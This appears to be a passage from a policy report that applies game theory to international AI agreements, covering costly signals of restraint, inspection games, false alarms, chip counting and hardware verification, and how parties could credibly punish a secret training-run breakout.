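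Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates at Purdue University, who played for up to a dollar or two a round. The computer told each player their own type and the chance that their partner was satisfied, which was one third, one half or two thirds. As the model predicts, pairs of satisfied players cooperated in the second round most often when the first round had a medium weight. Holding back was also stronger evidence that a player was satisfied when it was riskier. Satisfied players made up about half of all players, but they accounted for less than 60 percent of those who held back at the lowest weight and nearly 85 percent at the highest.

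But the students who played the game cooperated far less than the model predicts. When trust was one third, pairs of satisfied players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with first-round stakes in the middle of the range. Heads of government have more time to think and better advice than students playing for small sums, but they also have much more to lose, so they may be no less suspicious.

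On this reasoning, the US–China incident channel is too small a first step to reveal much, because a government planning a breakout could join it and give up almost nothing. A better test might be for each side to pause one line of research for a month, choosing one where a month's lead would be useful but not decisive. But nobody knows in advance how useful such a lead would be, especially if AI itself speeds up the research.

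### Offering a choice of terms

The party that lacks information can also act first by offering a choice that satisfied and dissatisfied parties would make differently. Economists call this **screening**. For example, an insurer might offer a cheaper policy to drivers who agree to pay the first part of any claim. That policy appeals mostly to drivers who expect few accidents.

Suppose a company offers its rival either a deep agreement with open inspection or a shallow one with no inspection. As before, the deep agreement is worth 1 to a satisfied rival and −1 to an exploiter. If the shallow agreement is worth 0.5 to both, a satisfied rival chooses the deep one and an exploiter chooses the shallow one. The company learns from this choice which type it faces, and an exploiter has no reason to pose as satisfied. If the shallow agreement were worth more than 1 to a satisfied rival, both types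 would choose it and the company could not tell them apart.

A party's requests for exemptions can serve the same purpose. Suppose a company thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be satisfied. It guesses that one in ten satisfied rivals would ask to keep a particular data center out of the inspections, perhaps to protect customers' data, and that half of all dissatisfied ones would. If the rival asks, the chance that it is satisfied falls to

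0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.23

If it does not ask, the chance rises to 73 percent. Either choice is stronger evidence than the single clean period in the earlier example. But a dissatisfied rival that knows how others will interpret the request may stop asking, unless the exemption would help it more than the suspicion harms it.

The company can then offer another way to address the rival's stated concern. If the rival says it is worried about customers' data, inspectors could check how much power the data center uses and which chips are running, without seeing the data. The concern is probably sincere if the rival accepts, and probably not if it raises a new objection to every such offer.

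Negotiating several exemptions together can also help. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites models in which costless statements can convey information about several issues even though they could convey none about a single issue. A company can call any one exemption vital, but it cannot rank two first if it has to say whether it would rather keep inspectors out of its data center or its research meetings. Its ranking may show where it has something to protect, but not whether that is a covert breakout attempt or a trade secret.

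### When a content party pretends to be dissatisfied

So far, the danger has been that a dissatisfied party pretends to be satisfied. But if the others offer compensation to any party that finds the agreement too burdensome, a satisfied party has a reason to pretend to be dissatisfied.

*How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) models a closely related problem. Two states can choose deep or shallow cooperation. Deep cooperation requires changes that are hard to undo, so it leaves each state worse off if the arrangement later collapses. A collapse would hurt a "vulnerable" state badly and a "nonvulnerable" one much less, but each state knows only its own situation. The nonvulnerable state could later use its advantage to demand new terms, though in principle it could compensate the vulnerable state in advance.

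A nonvulnerable state has reason to claim to be vulnerable whether or not the other state is. The claim might win it compensation from a nonvulnerable state, and it avoids having to compensate a vulnerable one. A forum in which states only describe their situations therefore cannot bring about deep cooperation between a vulnerable and a nonvulnerable state, even if someone could enforce the agreement and its benefits would easily cover the compensation.

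Urpelainen writes about vulnerability, which differs from dissatisfaction because a vulnerable state may have no wish to cheat. But any agreement that rewards parties for reluctance gives them the same incentive to exaggerate. If the leading AI developer offered technology to every company that threatened to leave a pause, even companies that wanted the pause would start threatening to leave.

If a company claims it would rather race than accept the present terms, the others can test the claim by refusing to pay and letting the talks stall. In the illustration with L = 3, a satisfied company's payoff would fall from 0.5 to −0.375 if the pause collapsed into a race, so it should give in. The lagging company in the earlier deadlock, by contrast, preferred a race to the pause and could walk out without being worse off. The test is dangerous because a bluffing company may hold out too long and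 start a race that neither side wanted. It also does not detect a company that dislikes a race but would still break out in secret.

Urpelainen considers costly signals as a solution, but doubts that many actions are easy for vulnerable states and hard for the others, since nonvulnerable states can usually adjust more easily. He also suggests delegating decisions to an international organization so that no state can demand new terms, though this works only where states can delegate them completely.

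Sharing technology as compensation risks strengthening a competitor. Between 1983 and 1985, France and West Germany failed to agree on building a fighter aircraft together, partly because the French worried that West Germany would learn the technology and then compete with them abroad. If an AI leader shared its know-how in exchange for a rival's restraint, it might likewise increase what the rival would gain from a breakout.

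### How a leading state could show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory of signals to the United States as the leading state in AI. They use "restraint" in a narrower sense than this report does. The leading state may keep building powerful AI, but it promises not to engage in "trampling", which means using that AI to threaten the survival of other countries. Its rivals might otherwise attack first because they fear what it could do with a decisive strategic advantage.

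In the model, the leading government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and then its rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose a war lowers each side's payoff by 2, and using the advantage is worth 5 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

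A restrained government would accept a cost of up to 2 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 7 because it would also get to dominate its rival. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Patell and Guest prove that neither sunk nor installment costs can separate the two types in this setting.

A penalty that applies only to trampling can still keep the peace. If it is at least 5, an aggressive government gains nothing by using its advantage. Both types of government accept the penalty, and the rival can hold off without knowing which type it faces. The two types behave differently only if an aggressive government would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could never use, for instance because it expects the rival to catch up.

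Real penalties of that size are hard to find. The following table sets out some of the measures that Patell and Guest discuss.

| Signal | What it would cost an insincere government | How the government could fake or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Private assurances | Nothing | By lying |
| Public promise | Its reputation, if it still needs one | By breaking the promise once it is dominant |
| Officials known for restraint | Some loss of control over policy | By replacing them |
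| Respect for sovereignty written into the rules for how AI models behave | Some delay and extra work | By rewriting the rules or retraining the models |
| Congressional say over a first strike | A political fight at home | By acting covertly or calling the strike something else |
| AI chips held in another country | The chips | By taking them back by force |
| Weapons that fire only after an attack | The offensive use of those weapons | By keeping other weapons or deceiving the sensors |

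The measures near the top are easy to take and to undo. A public promise may not be much more binding than a private one, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. A state that dominated the world would also have less reason to care what other states thought.

The wording of war powers legislation can determine whether it covers an attack with AI-designed weapons. A 2014 bill would have required consultation with Congress on combat operations lasting more than a week and carried out by members of the armed forces. A first strike with AI-designed weapons could be over in hours and involve no soldiers, so it could have fallen outside that requirement.

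Using chips is more promising because they are a reducible cost. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely, so there would be no date after which the United States could break its promise without penalty. But a stock of chips that is valuable today may be worth little to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a plan at present, and are not sure that it should.

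Some signals could make matters worse. If the Pentagon announced new safeguards for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready and speed up their own work.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is uncertain, as real rivals are. Suppose the rival thinks the leader has a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 40 percent chance of using it. The risk of trampling is then 20 percent. If the rival would lose 10 from being trampled and 1.5 from war, it attacks, because waiting has an expected loss of 2. If a few weak signals reduce the 40 percent to 25 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 1.25, and the rival waits. This seems to be the best case for weak signals, although they help only with a rival that was close to undecided.

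### What pledges, delays and access show about AI companies

AI companies have sent three main kinds of signal: public pledges, delays and access for outsiders. None of them separates the types as cleanly as the inspection in the worked example, and the reasons differ.

An insincere company gives up almost nothing when it makes a pledge. The pledge constrains the company a little if employees, customers or legislators would punish a breach. For instance, a company that openly broke its word might lose some of the employees who signed the joint statement on pacing AI. But a company could also pledge restraint to recruit such people, to discourage regulation or to persuade its competitors to slow down. A company that plans to break out has the strongest motive to persuade them.

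Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run is better evidence of its preferences than its essay, because the company gives up more by waiting and can't recover the lost weeks. Still, the delay is mostly a sunk cost, and an exploiter might give up more than a satisfied company would to make its rivals wait. A company might also postpone a run for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, a problem with the last model or a better method that is nearly ready. Outsiders could learn more from what the company did with the computers it had set aside. If it used them to run experiments for the same model or to serve paying customers, it gave up less than it seemed to.

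Access for outside evaluators comes closest to the inspection in the example, because a company with something to hide has more to lose by granting it. This is true only if the evaluators can inspect the places where a breakout would happen. A company could show them its announced models while a contractor hosts a secret training run, or give them more material than they can read. It might also welcome evaluators because it wants free testing or a good reputation with customers and regulators. Promising to admit them doesn't commit the company to slowing down.

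A company can withdraw access whenever it likes, but its rivals would probably notice and could take the withdrawal as a warning. This makes access more useful than a pledge that a company can break in secret.

The three signals should not be counted as independent evidence, because a company whose main aim is to avoid stricter laws could have that one reason for the pledge, the delay and the evaluators. Each signal is more convincing when the company sends it at a bad time for itself, such as when it is behind its rivals, they are not slowing down, and no legislature is considering a bill.

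### How long a signal remains informative

Even a perfect signal shows only what a party wanted when it sent the signal, and those preferences may change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A government may lose an election, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as they get closer to a decisive advantage.

A rival's willingness to wait depends on how likely a restrained leader is to turn aggressive. Suppose the rival would lose 2 units from war and 20 from being trampled. It refrains from attacking only if the chance of that change is no more than 2/20, or 10 percent. If the chance is 5 percent a year, a rival that is certain of the leader's good intentions today can wait when the advantage is two years away, because the chance of a change by then is 9.8 percent. When the advantage is three years away, the chance is 14.3 percent, and the rival attacks despite that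 certainty. The calculation assumes that nothing else would restrain the leaders after such a change, but a penalty larger than their gain from trampling the rival would do so, whatever they wanted.

Signals that a party has to keep sending go out of date more slowly than one-time signals. Patell and Guest recommend regular diplomacy partly for this reason, even though each assurance is weak. Evaluators who stay inside an AI company could serve this purpose better, because the company would have to decide again every day whether to let them in. By contrast, a company that paused a training run in December has not decided whether to pause the next one.

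## Monitoring: how likely, how fast and at what cost

An evaluator inside an AI company can reassure the company's rivals only if it would probably notice a breakout early enough for them to respond. False alarms have to be rare, or the rivals may punish a company that kept the agreement. The company also has to let the evaluator in, and it may refuse if the evaluator could learn too much.

### How often an inspector should come

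In the early 1960s, governments began paying game theorists to study arms inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the models that grew out of this work and now also cover auditing and environmental surveillance.

In the simplest inspection game, a company either complies or violates, and an inspector either visits or stays away. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. Suppose the company gains 1 from an unseen violation and loses 4 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 by visiting but averts a harm of 10 if there is a violation.

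| | Company complies | Company violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | Inspector −1, company 0 | Inspector −1, company −4 |
| **Inspector stays away** | Inspector 0, company 0 | Inspector −10, company 1 |

If the inspector always came, the company would comply, and the inspector could save money by staying away. But then the company would violate, which would give the inspector a reason to come back. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

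If the inspector comes with probability p, the company gains (1 − p) − 4p on average from a violation. This is zero when p is 20 percent. If the company violates with probability q, the inspector loses 10q on average by staying away, which equals the cost of a visit when q is 10 percent. So the inspector comes 20 percent of the time and the company violates 10 percent of the time.

The inspection rate therefore depends on the company's payoffs, and the violation rate on the inspector's. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the company becomes indifferent at an inspection rate of 10 percent, so the inspector visits half as often, but the company still violates 10 percent of the time. If it violated less, inspections would not be worth their cost, so the inspector would stop visiting and the company would again gain by violating. Cheaper inspections do reduce violations in this game. If a visit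 costs 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate falls to 5 percent.

A larger penalty can also reduce violations if the inspector collects it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) models ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, so a higher fine means fewer dodgers. The model also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus thinks the fines fell short in Munich partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors in time.

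### Why an inspector should commit in advance

In the illustration's equilibrium, the inspector loses 1 on average. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) describes how the inspector could do this with a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the other side can check.

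Suppose the inspector commits to a rate of 21 percent. A violation is now worth 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 to the company, so it complies, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21. A larger penalty now also helps. With a penalty of 9, a rate just above 10 percent is enough, and the inspector's loss falls to about 0.1.

A commitment to inspect is harder to keep than to make, because each visit to a compliant company looks like a waste of money. An inspector who skips the next visit saves its cost of 1, but a company that expects the inspector to skip visits will start to violate the agreement. A treaty could reduce the temptation to skip by fixing the inspection rate and paying for the inspections years ahead.

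An agreement should fix a rate of inspection, not just a number of visits. Suppose an inspector has three visits to use in twelve months, and a company planning one violation can count them. By von Stengel's formulas, the planned violation is worth 0.22 to the company, even though the inspector comes in a quarter of the months. After the third visit, the company can violate without risk. With six visits, the planned violation is worth less than 0.01. But if the inspector decided at random each month, with a 25 percent chance of a visit and no limit on the total, a violation would be worth −0.25 in any month.

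### Missed violations and late discoveries

Real inspections miss things. What deters a company is its chance of getting caught, which is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspection finds the violation. Avenhaus's condition for deterrence is that this chance must be higher than

gain / (gain + penalty)

In the illustration, the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4, so the chance of detection has to be above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, to deter the company. If inspectors find only half of the violations when they inspect, they have to come more than 40 percent of the time. If they find fewer than one in five, even constant inspection will not deter the company. A breakout in AI could bring a gain much larger than any penalty. With a gain of 36 and a penalty of 4, the chance of detection would have to be above 90 percent.

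Detection also has to come within the response window, the time in which the other parties can still respond to a breakout before it becomes decisive. If a violation is ongoing and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding it each month, they will take five months on average to find it, and their chance of finding it within three months is 49 percent. If a breakout becomes decisive after three months, they will be too late about half the time.

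Avenhaus models a facility with one thorough inspection at the end of the year, which is certain to find any violation, and some lighter visits before then. The violator gains more the longer its violation goes unnoticed. If the penalty is larger than the gain from a whole year of violation, the annual inspection is enough, and the lighter visits would only add false alarms. Otherwise, the lighter visits can help by shortening the time to discovery. An annual audit might be adequate for a promise to publish safety reports, but it would be nearly useless against a breakout that becomes decisive within six months.

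### False alarms

Inspectors who act on weaker evidence will catch more violations but also accuse more innocent parties. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of violators and 5 percent of those who comply. If one party in ten violates the agreement, 64 percent of the parties flagged are violators, but if one in a hundred does, only 14 percent are. A single alarm is therefore weaker evidence of cheating when deterrence works well and violations are rare.

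False alarms also make compliance less attractive. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 and a 30 percent chance of detection, a company loses 0.5 on average by violating. If a false alarm costs an innocent company 2, such as in lost business while it clears its name, complying is better only if the false-alarm rate is below 25 percent. If the innocent company has to pay the full penalty of 4, the rate must be below 12.5 percent. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who can choose the test's sensitivity, and credibly announces that choice, can find a level at which the other side complies.

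Sometimes the parties have to respond to evidence that they know probably has an innocent explanation. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members have agreed to limit production but cannot see how much the others sell. They see only the market price, which falls when a member secretly sells more or when customers buy less. If the members always ignored low prices, each would cheat. So whenever the price drops below a set level, they start a price war of fixed length and then return to cooperating. This threat can stop everyone from cheating, but price wars still break out when demand is weak.

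The same could happen to two AI companies. Suppose that each month a company gets 0.5 if both show restraint, 0.125 if both race, and 0.70 if it races alone. The companies can observe only a rough indicator of each other's work, such as electricity use. This indicator exceeds an agreed limit in 5 percent of months if both show restraint, and in 50 percent if one races. Whenever the limit is exceeded, both companies race for a set time.

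| False alarms, if both comply | Shortest race that deters a breakout | Average monthly payoff if nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 0.50 |
| 5% of months | 2 months | 0.47 |
| 20% of months | 3 months | 0.36 |

At the 5 percent rate, the companies have a 46 percent chance of starting at least one race in the first year, although neither has cheated. (The calculation treats a payoff next month as worth the same as one today.)

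A cartel can return to its old prices after a price war, but AI companies would keep whatever they had learned during two months of racing, so they would be wise to look for other evidence before responding to an alarm. If they required two independent indicators of the same quality to exceed their limits, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but the chance of detecting a breakout in a given month would also fall, from 50 percent to 25 percent.

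### Why honest parties may refuse inspection

Inspectors with access to everything would miss less and make fewer mistakes. States rarely allow such access because an inspector who can tell whether a military base contains banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this risk also explains why so few agreements limit arms.

In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating (the "transparency requirement"). But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement (the "security requirement"). Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the states cannot make a deal even though both would benefit from one.

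How much transparency they need depends on how quickly cheating works. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the arming state will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states together, all of which could go toward rewarding compliance. G is what success would be worth to the cheater compared with its punishment, and k is the cost of trying. If S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.1, τ has to be at least 33 percent when λ is 10 percent, and at least 88 percent when λ is 20 percent. Faster progress in AI could likewise force the parties to accept much more intrusive monitoring.

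If inspections revealed nothing useful for a conflict, the two states could always reach a deal in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would detect cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three sets of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but governments thought these mattered little. Limits on armies and air forces failed because they would have required inspections. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany was weak. Britain refused because inspections would have revealed how weak its own defenses were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

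During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear forces in 1964. They later agreed on SALT I, after satellites made it possible to count missile launchers without inspectors. The INF treaty covered mobile missiles that satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept them itself. The final treaty was less intrusive, partly because a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

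Iraq, the most striking case, had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs but also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Senior American officials still took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

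These cases show that fear of exposure can prevent an agreement, but not how often it does. The arms races involved account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Better inspection methods would not necessarily have prevented that spending. Germany and Japan, for example, abandoned their interwar commitments after political changes at home.

Refusing inspection therefore proves neither bad intent nor innocence. Iraq had no banned weapons to hide, yet it planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended. Suppose 60 percent of satisfied parties and 90 percent of dissatisfied ones would refuse a very intrusive inspection. If a party was thought 60 percent likely to be satisfied, a refusal would lower that to 50 percent, which is too small a change to justify starting a race.

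Inspectors may pose an even greater risk to an AI company than to a missile factory. A trained model is a set of files that a thief could copy, and an inspector might remember a valuable research idea after hearing it once. A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether the company complied. But both sides would have to trust it not to leak secrets or cover up violations, and the inspections in Iraq showed that a government can infiltrate such a body.

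### What inspectors can check in AI

Most proposals for monitoring AI are meant, like the missile sensor, to establish one fact without revealing anything else. They focus on the specialized chips that developers need to train and run advanced models, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and control more easily than data or algorithms.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what computers in data centers do, but probably could after those five years. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train a model across many small data centers almost as efficiently as in one large one. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after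 five years.

| Method | What it shows | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large investments in computing and power | Available now | Whatever the other side fails to hide |
| Chip counts | How much computing power a party has, and roughly where | Counting by hand is possible now; remote checks need more secure chips | Size and location of data centers |
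| Data-center inspection | Whether declared chips are present, intact and connected as agreed | Possible now, if the owner grants access | Security arrangements and other secrets on the site |
| Workload records | What the chips have been doing | Basic records are possible now; reliable checks need years of research | Code, data and business activity, unless the method hides them |
| Hardware features | Whether chips have followed agreed rules | Mostly at the design stage | Little if the design is sound, perhaps a great deal if it is not |
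| Interviews and whistleblowers | Research, plans and undeclared work | Available now | Trade secrets and the people who speak |

Intelligence can reveal a new power plant or an unusually large building, but it reveals little about what the computers inside are doing. It is still a useful check on declarations. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to search for violations and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear technology.

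#### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could start at the factories and with the stocks that countries declare. They could then visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but it needs the owner's permission.

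Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange messages with servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. This would reveal much less than a visit, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a determined government. Both methods also depend on an accurate starting count, because chips that inspectors never registered will not appear in later counts.

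#### Checking what the chips have done

A data center could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could check whether the unexplained computing time would be enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site's 10,000 chips provide 7.3 million chip-hours a month, and a forbidden run would take 20 million. If inspectors can confirm 90 percent of the recorded work, 0.73 million hours a month remain unexplained, and the run would take more than two years at that rate. With ten such sites together, it would take less than three months. Inspectors therefore have to set their standard for all the sites together, and 90 percent may be too low.

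Inspectors could confirm a record by repeating a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust. This could provide strong evidence, but no such data center exists yet, and building one would be hard because each side would fear that the other could read its code. Inspectors could instead look at outward signs, such as power consumption, which expose less. Scher and Thiergart think these signs would be hard to interpret reliably if a government were trying to mislead the inspectors.

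They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a user's question with text requires much less. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a small group of chips and only slow ones to the outside. The group could then serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access and fairly small changes to existing technology, but they would not have to see any code.

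#### Building the rules into hardware

Aarne and Petrie describe a more ambitious system in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip, checks what it does and can enforce agreed rules. The system could confirm that a company had kept within a limit without revealing the model it was training. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. In 2026, the *Summary* of their work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still described this as a proposed design. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. It wants an international agreement and has good reason to hope that verification will work, so its caution about the technology carries some weight.

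Governments would also have to trust the processor. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and China might fear that an American security chip had been weakened too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the system together, or that each could supply its own processor, with the system working only if both agreed. The second option might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

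Inspectors would have to watch production too. If they examined one in every 1,000 devices at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 faulty devices. For a batch of 100, the chance would be about 10 percent. Sampling would therefore do more to uphold a limit on large training runs, which need many chips, than to protect a secret that a few faulty devices could leak.

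#### Asking people

Employees know things that chips don't record, such as why a project exists and whether a company has described it honestly. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for many kinds of claims, and note that both have strong precedent. These methods would probably work less well where employees fear prison for speaking to foreigners. An employee may also be mistaken or have a grudge, so inspectors would need to check an accusation before anyone acted on it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could combine some advantages of interviews and inspections, since they could talk to staff and inspect the work directly.

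### Training runs, algorithms and internal use

A limit on large training runs is the easiest of the stricter AI rules to monitor. Such runs need many chips, much power and fast connections, and they last long enough to give inspectors several chances to notice them. But Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to verify that a data center inspectors already know about is not taking part in a large run. The limit would also weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that it allowed increasingly capable models.

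A ban on improving algorithms would be much harder to check. Researchers can develop an idea in conversation and test it in experiments that use far less computing power than any plausible limit on training would allow. Counting chips would not reveal this work, and workload records would help only if inspectors understood the purpose of each experiment. To learn that, they would have to read code and question researchers, which would expose the information the company most wants to keep from its rivals.

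A company that has paused training can still run its existing models internally, including as research assistants that help design the next one. The chips' activity may look much the same as when they serve customers. Limits on the connections between chips would not prevent internal use, because they are designed to leave enough capacity to run a model. To enforce a rule about internal use, inspectors would have to know where every copy of the model was and what people were asking it to do. Scher and Thiergart think this could be feasible if strong security kept the model inside a few closely monitored data centers.

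Testing finished models could show whether capabilities were rising despite a pause, whatever the cause. Inspectors would need proof that the company had given them its real model and not a weaker one. Secure areas within chips may soon allow basic checks of this kind, though a well-resourced government could probably defeat them. But MIRI notes that in 2026 capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so a model that passes might still have abilities that nobody thought to look for.

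Rivals trying to verify Anthropic's delay could probably find out whether it had begun pre-training its next model if they had access to its data centers. They would find it much harder to judge its progress through the smaller-scale research that Amodei says is continuing. An agreement that covered only large training runs could therefore shift effort into research that inspectors cannot see. The naval treaties had a similar weakness, since the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade but continued to build up other forces.

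## Credible responses to a violation

Even if inspectors find a secret training run in good time, the company that started it still benefits if nobody acts on their report. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied this problem for the research organization RAND. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gain. He returned to the problem the following year in an article titled "After Detection—What?"

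*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarizes Iklé's answers. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious violator but would have less effect on an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect another policy it cared about more. The injured country could also rearm until it was back where it would have been without the agreement. But a violator who expects nothing worse than that is making what Iklé called a "heads you lose, tails we're even" bet, in which he gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before the agreement if somebody does.

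Iklé therefore thought the injured country had to threaten more than a return to the old situation. It had to show that it would pay for a larger defense and also risk a fiercer arms race. He called this a "double sacrifice" and doubted that such a policy would succeed.

### When the threat of a race is enough

A return to racing can be a real punishment if the agreement was worth having, because the violator loses its benefits in every later period. Suppose two companies choose each month whether to hold back or advance, and each sees at the end of the month what the other did. They agree that if either breaks out, both will race from then on. Each values a payoff next month at d times the same payoff today, where d is the discount factor. A company that always complies gets C every month, which is worth

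C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d)

If it breaks out, it gets T once and R in every month after that:

T + dR / (1 − d)

Complying is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

In the earlier illustration with L = 1, T is 0.70, C is 0.50 and R is 0.125, so d has to be at least 0.20/0.575, or about 0.35, which means that only a company that cared very little about next month would break the agreement.

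Now suppose that inspectors have only a probability q of noticing a violation in any given month. By cheating for a month, the company gains T − C. It also runs a risk q of losing C − R in every later month, a loss worth d(C − R)/(1 − d) today. The risk outweighs the gain if

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − C) / [d(C − R)]

With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, q must be at least 6 percent. Inspectors could miss a violation in sixteen months out of seventeen and still deter it.

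Iklé's worry applies again when the pause is worth little more than the race. If C were 0.20 instead of 0.50, d would have to be at least 0.87, and at d = 0.9 the inspectors would need a 74 percent chance each month of noticing a violation.

### Why these figures flatter AI agreements

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for states that notice a violation only after a delay. If the delay is Δ years and the states discount the future at a rate r, the agreement holds when

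exp(−rΔ) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With the payoffs above and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, Δ could be as long as ten and a half years. Nobody would sign an AI agreement that let a rival train models in secret for a decade.

The formulas are this generous because they assume that every period starts from the same position. A country that breaks a trade agreement for a year collects a year's extra profit, but this has little effect on the trade war that follows. A company that breaks a pause, however, keeps the model it has trained, so it enters the race ahead of the others and may already have won.

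To allow for this, suppose that each month of a breakout has a probability x of making it decisive. The violator then gets T in every later month, whatever anyone does. If the breakout is not yet decisive, inspectors notice it with probability q, as before. The two conditions keep their form, but d(1 − x) takes the place of d. With d = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance each month that the breakout becomes decisive | Monthly chance of detection needed |
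|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 95% |
| Above 61% | Even certain detection is not enough |

A decisive win would probably be worth more than 0.70 a month, which would push these figures higher.

Experts disagree about how large x might be. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI systems could improve their successors so quickly that one state gained a decisive lead. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead, and Fearon himself doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require a lead of many steps in capability rather than one. They add that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. Poor security therefore helps an agreement in one way, since a breakout is less decisive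 if the other side can steal the result. Better security is desirable for most other reasons, but it would raise x.

### When punishment hurts the punisher

As in the game of chicken, a party cannot credibly threaten to race in response to a violation if it would rather hold back alone. The companies most worried about AI are therefore the least able to protect an agreement by threatening to resume work, so they need another way to respond to violations.

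They could also leave the response to someone less reluctant to act. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, mentions serious suggestions during the Cold War that nuclear weapons should be put at the direct disposal of German troops, on the grounds that the Germans would hesitate less than the Americans to use them and that Soviet leaders knew it. A cautious AI company might similarly rely on a government that is less afraid of a race. But anyone quick to punish violations will probably also be quick to act on false alarms.

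### The temptation to forgive

Suppose Ruth and Karim agreed that if either baker opened on a Sunday, both would open for the next ten Sundays. Karim opens once, then apologizes on Monday and suggests that they both go back to resting. Ruth doesn't want to work ten Sundays for almost no money, so she accepts. Karim keeps his extra takings and avoids the punishment. If he could foresee that she would accept, the threat never deterred him.

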